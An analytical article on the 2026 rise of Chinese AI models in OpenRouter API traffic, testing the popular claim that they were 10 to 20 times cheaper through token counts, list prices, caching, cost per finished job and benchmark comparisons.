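# The price gap behind Chinese AI models' surge in API traffic in 2026

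## What surged in 2026, and what part was price said to play?

During 2026, AI models made by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent overtook American models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models from many companies. American models had dominated the platform until the start of the year, but by November the Chinese models processed more than half of the text that passed through it. The press and market analysts usually attributed the shift to the Chinese models' lower prices. By a common estimate, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic charged 10 to 20 times as much for their models.

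### Buying a model by the token

Most people use AI models through a chat window, but developers mostly use them through an API (application programming interface), a connection through which one program sends requests to another. For example, a company that wants to sort its customers' emails writes a program that sends each email to a model over the API and gets a label back. The program may do this a million times a day without anyone typing anything.

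Sellers charge for this by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Sellers usually set one price per million tokens for input (the text the program sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer). Programs tend to send the same long text repeatedly, such as a set of instructions or the record of a job so far. Sellers often store this text and charge less when it is sent again, a discount listed as the price for cached input.

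In mid-July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and all open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. Any company with the hardware can then act as a host, running the model and selling access to it. Customers who want an open-weight Chinese model can therefore compare prices among hosts, some of which aren't Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameters of their flagship models, so anyone who wants one has to accept the price the developer sets.

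A developer buys credit on OpenRouter and picks a model. OpenRouter then forwards each request to a host that runs the model, or to another host if the first one returns an error. It charges the host's price without a markup and makes its money from a 5.5 percent fee on credit purchases. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter had more than 5 million developers, over 300 models and more than 60 hosts.

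Developers can switch models easily on OpenRouter because every model is behind the same connection, so trying a rival means changing a name in the code. Using account-level data licensed from OpenRouter, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the average account used more than five models. If price affects developers' choice of model anywhere, it should do so on this platform.

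### From 7 trillion tokens a week to 210 trillion

In the week that ended on November 24, 2025, OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens, and MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model among the nine most used, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). Chinese models first passed American ones in the week of February 9 to 15, 2026, by 4.12 trillion tokens to 2.94 trillion, according to *国产AI模型调用量首超美国 排行榜5强占4席 MiniMax称霸* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条. The same article reported that 47 percent of the platform's users were American and 6 percent Chinese as of the previous year, so the growth did not come mainly from Chinese developers.

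Total traffic had reached 27 trillion tokens by the week to April 5. *China 5*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, attributed 12.96 trillion of that to Chinese models and 3.03 trillion to American ones, and it was the fifth week in a row that Chinese models led. They lost the lead for two weeks in the second half of April. *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量再超美國，騰訊混元Hy3 preview登頂*, from the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通, reported that they regained it in the week of April 27 to May 3. They have led every week since, and the week to November 22 was the 30th in a row. Total traffic that week was 210 trillion tokens, about 29 times the figure a year earlier.

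### What the national totals count

These national totals cover fewer models than they appear to. OpenRouter ranks models, and newspapers then sort them by country. The weekly tally that other outlets repeat comes largely from a Chinese newspaper, the National Business Daily. Its reporter 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席*, describes the tally as the paper's own calculation from the models on OpenRouter's list. OpenRouter's main chart names only the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others".

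For the week to April 5, the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網's *陸 AI 模型調用量 連五周超美* lists the traffic of each of the six Chinese models in the top nine: 4.6, 3.08, 1.64, 1.26, 1.19 and 1.19 trillion tokens. These add up to exactly 12.96 trillion, the "Chinese total" for that week. The comparison therefore leaves out every other Chinese model on the platform and every American model outside the three in the top nine.

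Counting only the top nine models leaves out a lot of traffic and seems to understate the American share more than the Chinese. In the last week of June, American models in the top nine had 9 percent of all tokens. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026), citing the research firm Exponential View, put the share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in June at 33 percent, down from 72 percent a year earlier. American usage was apparently spread over many moderately used models, while Chinese usage was concentrated in a few heavily used ones. The fall from 72 to 33 percent is large, but much less extreme than the five-to-one Chinese lead among the top nine that week.

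| Week ending (2026) | All traffic, trillion tokens | Chinese models in the top nine | American models in the top nine | Everything else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 5 | 27.0 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 11.0 | Center for China Analysis |
| May 3 | 23.9 | 7.94 | 3.26 | 12.7 | 經濟通 |
| June 7 | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.20 | 18.7 | 宋 |
| June 28 | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 | 22.1 | 宋 |
| November 22 | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 79.6 | Yicai Global |

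In the week that opened the 30-week run, more than half of the traffic belonged to neither national total.

Chinese models also overtook American ones on wider counts, though by less. The Korean site 오마이뉴스's *미국이 1등 향해 달릴 때 중국은 시장을 장악했다* added up the top twenty models for April and got 50 percent Chinese and 41 percent American. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, from the French business site JDN, uses data for the whole platform and shows Chinese models ahead on almost every day from about March 19, with close to two thirds of usage by July. An American lead in late April is hard to reconcile with that data, so the two-week break probably has more to do with which models made the top nine than with any return to American models. The middle of March is a better date for the shift than the start of May.

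The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter as cost gap* cited somewhat lower figures from the broadcaster CNBC: the share was above 30 percent every week from February 8 and peaked at 46 percent, up from an average of 11 percent the year before. Although the counts differ on the level, they all show the share rising several-fold within months.

Some of the traffic was free to users. Developers often launch a model with a free preview, when anyone can use it through the API at no charge, and OpenRouter ranks free versions separately. In the week to April 5, two models marked as free, from Alibaba and StepFun, made up 45 percent of the Chinese total. In the week to May 3, a free Tencent preview was the most-used model on the platform and made up 38 percent. Free models explain some of the biggest weeks, but over a longer period JDN put free Chinese models at about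 10 percent of OpenRouter's traffic and concluded that they don't explain the rise.

### What a token count can't show

Token totals are also an odd measure of popularity. OpenRouter cautions that its rankings don't measure users or spending, and that models differ in how much they write and how they split text into tokens. A model that gives longer answers ranks higher for the same number of requests.

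Agents make this worse. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, calling outside tools and typically rereading the record of earlier steps each time. Borri and colleagues found that requests that call a tool grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to roughly half by April 2026. Much of the resulting volume is repeated text. For one DeepSeek model released in September, cached text accounted for about 90 percent of the tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for* (2026). Shares of requests are more even than shares of tokens, and shares of spending differ from both. In the first week of November, DeepSeek led with 31.8 percent of requests, and OpenAI came second with 19.3 percent.

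OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic that passes through it. They exclude what customers buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek directly or through the big cloud companies, what firms run on their own machines, and all use of consumer apps. Borri and colleagues estimated OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at about 2 percent. They compared its pace in May 2026, about 100 trillion tokens a month, with an estimated world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion, which they built up from Google's disclosure that it alone processed 3.2 quadrillion a month.

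Even 2 percent may be too high. China's National Data Bureau put use within China at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March, or about 4.2 quadrillion a month, according to *中國AI大模型調用量領跑全球 已達美國2.5倍* on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. That plus Google's 3.2 quadrillion already exceeds the top of the range, before counting OpenAI or anyone else. This is a rough check, because the bureau and Google may not count tokens the same way. OpenRouter's traffic has grown almost ninefold since early May, so its share may have risen, depending on how fast everyone else grew.

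The Center for China Analysis headlined an April item with the claim that Chinese models drove nearly half of the world's AI traffic. The figure was 12.96 trillion of 27 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which carries perhaps 2% of the world's traffic. More importantly, the item relayed a warning that OpenRouter's users lean towards developers who watch prices. Their response to low prices is therefore a poor guide to how a bank or a hospital would respond.

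### Where "10 to 20 times" came from

By the end of February 2026, the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua had reported on the first week in which Chinese models took the top three places. It compared MiniMax M2.5, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 and $25. It said Claude was roughly 10 to 20 times more expensive and that the same was true of comparable products from OpenAI and Google, though it gave no prices for those.

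Claude Opus 4.6 cost 17 times as much as MiniMax M2.5 for input and 23 times as much for output, and any mix of the two falls in between. Without caching, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would have cost 7.5 cents on Opus 4.6 and about 0.4 cents on M2.5, an 18-fold difference. For this pair of models, "10 to 20 times" is if anything a little low. The National Business Daily compared the same pair in the same week but used only output prices, which gave 22.7 times, 星岛头条 reported.

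But that figure compares only one pair of models, and other pairs give different numbers. In March, 鉅亨網 relayed a gap of up to 50 times, based on a Chinese price of about $0.30 and American prices of $5 to $15. In August, Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compared the output prices of DeepSeek V4 Flash ($0.28) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($25) and found a gap of 89 times. The lowest estimate comes from OpenRouter, which has the best view of the prices. Its Justin Summerville told CNBC that Chinese open-weight models typically cost 60 to 90 percent less than the American flagships. That is a gap of 2.5 to 10 times, and the popular range starts at the top of it.

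ITC.ua wrote that unnamed experts considered pricing the decisive factor in the surge, and Sinolytics called price "the core driver". Others looked beyond price. The National Business Daily cited both cost and performance, and thought the Chinese models had caught up on performance. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, quoted by ITC.ua, pointed to the heavy use of Chinese models in agents run by American companies. JDN credited a wave of good, cheap new releases. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai Global that customers were shifting their attention from what a model can do to what they get for their money, which is a claim about value rather than price alone.

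These accounts rest mostly on the fact that cheap models appeared at the top of a ranking. That is some evidence that price mattered, but the ranking would look the same if developers had chosen the models because they were new and good, and the models also happened to be cheap.

There are two claims to test. The first is that the Chinese models cost 10 to 20 times less to use. List prices alone can't settle this, because a model saves less if it needs three times as many tokens for a job or has to start over after failing. The second is that developers switched because of the price gap and would otherwise have stayed with American models. This could be false even if the gap was as large as claimed.

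## How large was the gap in price per token?

In May 2026, the two American flagships, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, cost from 2 to more than 100 times as much per token as Chinese models. Both cost $5 per million input tokens. For output, GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million tokens and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $25. Prices among the Chinese models differed by a factor of 18 for input and 27 for output, so the size of the gap depended mostly on which Chinese model was used in the comparison.

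### List prices in May 2026

The prices below are in US dollars per million tokens and come mostly from the developers' price pages. The American prices are from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in effect from May 12, and OpenAI's *API Pricing*. The Chinese prices are from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, MiniMax's *Pay as You Go*, Z.ai's *Pricing* for the GLM models, and Moonshot AI's price page for its Kimi models. In October, MiniMax charged the same price for M2.7 that the tracking site Price Per Token had recorded in March.

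Alibaba publishes its Qwen prices in yuan. The dollar prices for Qwen come from *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a news item by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and from the price tracker LLM Reference.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, promotional price | 0.435 | 0.003625 | 0.87 |
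| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 4.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original list price | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.50 | 0.25 | 7.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
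| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |

V4 Pro appears twice because DeepSeek sold it at a 75 percent discount during May. The cached prices for Qwen apply to text the customer asked Alibaba to store. Text that Alibaba stores automatically costs twice as much to reuse.

### How the gap depends on the pair

Most developers sell models of several sizes. V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku are small models for simple or high-volume work, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Max are meant for the hardest jobs. The next table shows the American price divided by the Chinese price for a dozen pairs of models.

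| Chinese model | American model | Input, times as much | Output, times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | GPT-5.5 | 36 | 107 |
| V4 Pro, promotional | GPT-5.5 | 11 | 34 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | GPT-5.5 | 17 | 25 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Opus 4.7 | 17 | 21 |
| V4 Pro, original | GPT-5.5 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Opus 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
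| Kimi K2.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| V4 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | 5.4 | 16 |
| V4 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| V4 Pro, original | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.4 | 1.3 |

ITC.ua's February comparison still held in May. MiniMax and Anthropic had each released a newer model at the old list price, so the price gap between MiniMax M2.7 and Opus 4.7 was about the same as the gap between M2.5 and Opus 4.6. For output, the gap was 21 times. ITC.ua's figures give 23 times because they use $1.10 for MiniMax's output price instead of the listed $1.20.

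But MiniMax was unusually cheap. At list price, the American flagships cost between 2 and 9 times as much as V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Max, for both input and output tokens.

The figures of 36 and 107 compare DeepSeek's small model with OpenAI's most expensive one, so they combine the gap between Chinese and American prices with the gap between small and large models, which is big on its own. In *DeepSeek V4*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prices of a dozen models on the day DeepSeek released V4. The smallest OpenAI model in his comparison, GPT-5.4 nano, cost $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output, about one twenty-fifth as much as GPT-5.5 on both. A developer who could make do with a small model could therefore get a 20-fold saving without leaving OpenAI. GPT-5.4 nano cost only 1.4 times as much as V4 Flash for input and 4.5 times as much for output.

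The last row of the table is an exception to the usual price gap. At its original list price, V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for input and only about a quarter less for output.

A fair price comparison pairs models of similar ability. In the paper it published with V4, which Willison quotes, DeepSeek put V4 Pro slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about three to six months behind the best models. If GPT-5.4 is the closest match, it cost 1.4 times as much as V4 Pro for input and 4.3 times as much for output at V4 Pro's original price. At V4 Pro's promotional price, GPT-5.4 cost 5.7 times as much for input and 17 times as much for output.

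### Promotions, outdated prices and percentages

V4 Pro's price changed so much within weeks that two careful people could have calculated very different gaps in the same month. DeepSeek launched it on April 24 at $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output. A 75 percent discount then brought output down to $0.87. Because the discount was due to end on May 31, someone could reasonably have ignored it and reported that GPT-5.5 cost 9 times as much for output, rather than 34 times. But on May 22 DeepSeek announced that the promotional price would become the standard one, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026), so the lower price was the better guide to what customers would pay in June. That price didn't last the year. By September DeepSeek charged six times as much for V4 Pro's cached input, and twelve times as much at peak hours.

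Outdated prices cause larger errors. Yang (2026) wrote in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* that Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than 170 times as much as DeepSeek's V3.2, based on output prices of $75 and $0.42. But Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.6. $75 was the price of Opus 4.1 and older models, which Anthropic still sold in May at their original rates. At $25, Opus 4.6 cost about 60 times as much as V3.2. This figure again compares one of the cheapest Chinese models with one of the most expensive American ones, and it covers only output prices.

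The same kind of mistake can make the gap look too small. The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated* compared V4 Pro's new output price of $0.87 with GPT-5's $10, a gap of 11 times. OpenAI's flagship by then was GPT-5.5 at $30, so the correct gap was 34 times.

A 10-fold price gap means 90 percent cheaper and a 20-fold gap means 95 percent, so "up to 90 percent cheaper" reaches only the bottom of the "10 to 20 times" range, though the two sound alike. The Decoder relayed an estimate by OpenRouter's Justin Summerville of 60 to 90 percent, or 2.5 to 10 times, which fits the larger Chinese models well. At list price, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were 72 to 84 percent cheaper than Opus 4.7.

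Customers also often pay something other than the list price:

- **Batch work.** OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for jobs that can wait. A company that sorts its emails overnight could have used GPT-5.5 for $2.50 and $15, only 1.4 and 4.3 times V4 Pro's original price. Alibaba offers a similar discount on some Qwen models, but DeepSeek's price page lists none.
- **Long prompts.** OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-5.5 and raises the output price by half when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. DeepSeek has a single rate for prompts of up to a million tokens. For very long prompts the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro at its original price was therefore about 6 times for input and 13 for output.
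- **Place of purchase.** In *Model inference pricing*, Alibaba Cloud charges 12 yuan per million input tokens for Qwen3.7-Max in Beijing and 18.7 yuan in Singapore, 56 percent more. Meanwhile, LLM Reference listed Qwen3.6-Plus on OpenRouter at about a third below the price in the table above.

How a model splits text into tokens affects the bill as well as the rankings. Anthropic's *Pricing* notes that Claude models from 4.7 on produce about 30 percent more tokens for the same text than earlier ones. Opus 4.7 had the same list price as Opus 4.6, but a customer who sent it the same documents paid about 30 percent more. Measured in Opus 4.6's tokens, Opus 4.7's input price was about $6.50 rather than $5. On that basis, it cost about 22 times as much as MiniMax M2.7 for input and 27 times as much for output, instead of 17 and 21.

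### What one step of a coding agent cost

Since input, cached input and output have different prices, the gap between two models also depends on how many tokens of each kind a task uses. Compared with V4 Pro at its original price, GPT-5.5 costs 3 times as much when a program sends 1,000 tokens and gets back a 10-token label, and 7.5 times as much when it gets back a 2,000-token article.

Agents are another case because they send the same text repeatedly. Suppose a coding agent is halfway through fixing a bug. For its next step, it sends 50,000 tokens, consisting of its instructions, the files it has opened and a record of its work so far. The host has already cached 90 percent of this from the previous step. The model then writes 1,000 tokens, perhaps a change to one file. The 90 percent share is realistic, at least for DeepSeek, since Yicai Global reported about the same share for one of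 DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter.

For GPT-5.5, the 5,000 new input tokens cost 2.5 cents, the 45,000 cached tokens 2.25 cents and the output 3 cents, for a total of 7.75 cents. For V4 Pro at its original list price, the same items cost 0.87, 0.07 and 0.35 cents, for a total of 1.28 cents. GPT-5.5 costs 6 times as much for this step.

The table below repeats the calculation for the other models. It assumes every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true of real jobs. The blended price is the cost of the step divided by its 51,000 tokens, then multiplied by a million.

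| Model | Cost of the step, cents | Blended price, dollars per million tokens | GPT-5.5 costs this many times as much | The same without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | 0.11 | 0.02 | 70 | 38 |
| V4 Pro, promotional | 0.32 | 0.06 | 24 | 12 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.78 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.16 | 0.23 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| V4 Pro, original | 1.28 | 0.25 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
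| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.45 | 0.28 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.60 | 0.31 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.31 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.13 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.35 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.25 | 1.42 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.75 | 1.52 | 1 | 1 |

Caching roughly doubled DeepSeek's price advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for repeated text that had been cached, while DeepSeek charged a fiftieth for V4 Flash and less than a hundredth for V4 Pro. Cached text cost 17 to 20 percent of the normal input price on Kimi, GLM and MiniMax M2.7, so caching slightly narrowed their advantage. Most press comparisons use only the input and output prices and therefore miss the difference in cache discounts, which can matter more than the headline prices for agents.

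The low cached price applies only while the host still has the text stored. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes, or for an hour at a higher charge. If the agent in the example runs a ten-minute test on Opus 4.7 with the five-minute option, all 50,000 tokens count as new at the next step, which then costs at least 27.5 cents instead of about 7. For a badly built agent, fixing the caching could save as much as switching to a model that costs a quarter as much.

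### An average over many models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, has compared average prices instead of individual pairs of models. After adjusting for differences in billing, it put the average price in China at 13.46 yuan in 2026 and the price of typical overseas models at 117.8 yuan, about 8.7 times as much, according to Global Times (2026).

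Global Times doesn't explain the adjustment or give the unit, which is presumably a million tokens. At the article's exchange rate, 117.8 yuan is about $17.70. That is close to $17.50, the unweighted average of GPT-5.5's input and output prices, and more than ten times the model's blended price in the agent example. CAICT therefore probably gave output much more weight than it has in agent traffic, and cached input much less weight.

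The two averages don't cover the same kinds of model either. The overseas figure is for typical models launched since the start of 2026, while the Chinese figure is an average for the domestic market. If the Chinese average includes older and smaller models, part of the 8.7 comes from differences in age or size. The Chinese average also reflects what customers in China pay, which for some Qwen models is well below the price abroad. Both points suggest that 8.7 is somewhat too high for an American developer choosing between current models. Since CAICT's report came out in October, its averages may also include prices that changed after May.

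CAICT also found that the average Chinese price had nearly doubled from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025. The average rose in the year of the surge even as DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro. Overseas prices also rose sharply, so the increase doesn't show that the gap had narrowed.

### When "10 to 20 times" is a fair summary

The popular range is about right for a developer who moved from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 to MiniMax M2.7, which cost 13 to 14 times less on the agent step and 17 to 25 times less by list price. A move from GPT-5.5 to Qwen3.6-Plus also fits, at the bottom of the range. V4 Pro fit only with the discount, when the agent step cost 12 times less than on GPT-5.5 without caching and 24 times less with it.

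The popular figure of "10 to 20 times" is too high by a factor of two or more for Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Max, and far too low for V4 Flash. As a general claim about Chinese models, "2 to 10 times" would have been closer for the larger ones, and it fits CAICT's average and Summerville's estimate better. The popular figure better describes what someone would save by switching from an American flagship to one of the cheaper Chinese models.

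That saving is also a poor measure of what Chinese models offered that American ones didn't. By the agent calculation, GPT-5.4 mini cost less per step than Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 or V4 Pro at its original price, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost less than the first two. Developers who chose one of those Chinese models over a cheaper American one can't have done so for the price per token. They may have expected better work, or fewer tokens for the same work. By November, Willison (2026) thought that comparing prices per token no longer made much sense, because models now differ so widely in how many tokens they need to solve the same problem (*99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*).

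## How much less did equally good work cost?

For most Chinese models, the price gap was much smaller per finished job than per token. In April 2026, running a standard set of tests cost 3 to 9 times as much on the American flagships as on the larger Chinese models. At some settings, American models scored better than those Chinese models and cost about the same to run. The main exception was DeepSeek, whose small model, V4 Flash, by August cost at most a tenth as much per test as an American model with the same score.

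### Why a cheaper model can cost more

The cost of a job depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and added up the costs. In 55 of 252 comparisons between two models (22 percent), the one with the lower list price cost more. The paper's revised version covers twelve benchmarks, including some for agents, and reports a share of 32 percent.

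Most of the reversals came from reasoning, which users pay for as output. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered one question from a mathematics contest, but GPT-5.2 generated about 1,000 tokens and Gemini about 12,000. Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much, even though its output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning, 70 percent of the reversals disappeared.

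Their study included two Chinese models, which came out very differently:

| Model | List price, input plus output, dollars | Bill for all nine benchmarks, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.50 | 23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.25 | 53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.60 | 290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.00 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.00 | 768 |

By list price, Opus 4.6 cost 8 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but its bill was only 2.6 times as high. Compared with MiniMax M2.5, Opus's list price was 20 times as high and its bill was 33 times as high. Kimi K2.5's bill was nearly 8 times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, despite Kimi's lower list price. This comparison is a little unfair to Kimi because Haiku apparently answered without long reasoning and the bills aren't adjusted for how many answers were right.

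Agents spend most of their tokens rereading text, but the length of what they write still matters because output is expensive. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the costs of a coding agent at the list prices of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. With reasoning set low, output made up 3.6 percent of the tokens but 54 percent of the cost.

The same prompt can take more tokens on one model than on another. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a small Qwen model split prompts into about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's models did, so its input would cost about twice as much as a comparison of per-token prices suggests. Kimi K2.5 used almost exactly as many tokens as OpenAI's models.

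### Failures and checking

Users also pay for attempts that fail, and for finding out which ones failed. A simple formula covers all of this:

cost of a finished job = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

The formula divides by the chance of success because a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four. The cloud services company DoiT (2026) uses a similar formula and adds the cost of cleaning up after errors that the checks miss.

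Suppose an American model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a Chinese model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 50 percent of the time. The table shows the cost of a finished job with each model.

| Cost of checking one attempt | American model | Chinese model | American model costs this many times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.25 | $0.20 | 6.3 |
| $0.10 | $1.38 | $0.40 | 3.4 |
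| $0.50 | $1.88 | $1.20 | 1.6 |
| $1.40 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 1.0 |
| $5.00 | $7.50 | $10.20 | 0.7 |

The Chinese model's cost advantage disappears when each check costs $1.40, which pays for 84 seconds of work by a person earning $60 an hour. If the model uses three times as many tokens as assumed, each attempt costs 30 cents, and the advantage disappears when a check takes that person 52 seconds.

When a program can check the work at almost no cost, the cheap model in this example is a better buy than the American one unless its success rate falls below 8 percent. A developer who sorts emails, or whose code comes with good automatic tests, therefore keeps most of the price advantage, but a law firm that reads every draft does not.

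Some models can't do certain jobs at any price. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) tested MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 30 command-line tasks, and neither solved any of them. ITC.ua's "10 to 20 times" figure is for MiniMax M2.5, whose low price was no advantage on these tasks.

### Two companies' results

The Decoder's *Snowflake CEO finds GLM-5.2 competitive with Opus 4.7* reports most of the numbers needed for the formula. Snowflake, an American data company, ran Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 three times on each of 103 programming tasks. Opus succeeded on 53.7 percent of first attempts and GLM on 47.6 percent. Opus used 439 million tokens and GLM used 860 million.

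GLM-5.2 had the same list price as GLM-5.1. If the mix of tokens was the same as in the earlier coding agent example, the blended price was $0.45 per million tokens for GLM and $1.42 for Opus, about three times as much. At those prices, the whole test would have cost about $390 on GLM and $620 on Opus, or $1.26 and $2.02 per attempt. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per finished task of $2.65 on GLM and $3.76 on Opus.

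Opus cost 3.1 times as much as GLM per token, 1.6 times as much per attempt and 1.4 times as much per finished task. The gap narrowed mostly because GLM used nearly twice as many tokens, and only slightly because it succeeded less often. GLM would lose its remaining cost advantage if checking cost about $4.70 per attempt, or just under five minutes of the checker's time at $60 an hour.

The same test shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If that were true, GLM would have solved 86 percent of the tasks within three attempts and Opus 90 percent, but they solved 66 and 67 percent. Some tasks are too hard for a model, and paying for more attempts doesn't help much. On one such task, GLM called outside tools 411 times in 24 minutes and failed all three attempts, while Opus solved it with 49 calls in 9 minutes.

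The Call Center Doctors, a small consultancy, calculated the cost per accepted code change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*. In September its agents made 5,610 changes with Claude, at about $1 each. The same tokens on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have cost about 63 cents per change. When the firm assumed that DeepSeek would need more tokens, fail more often and need Claude to check its work, its estimate rose to between $1.15 and $4.90. These are guesses, since DeepSeek wrote no code in the test.

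The firm paid so little for Claude because it used flat-rate subscriptions. At Anthropic's list prices, the same work would have cost about $140,000, or $25 per change. DeepSeek would have cost about one-fortieth of that, but more than half of what the firm actually paid, even before counting the cost of any extra checking.

Checking also costs more when a model seldom admits that it doesn't know. According to *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94 percent, which means that when it didn't know an answer, it nearly always gave one anyway. The rate was 36 percent for Opus 4.7 but 86 percent for GPT-5.5, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models.

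### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published the most detailed official comparison on May 1. It evaluated V4 Pro in April, the month of the model's release, on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

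| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
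| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| All | Elo score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics benchmark and within six on both science benchmarks. It beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests. But every model in the table scored at least 90 percent in mathematics, so those tests were too easy to distinguish between the models.

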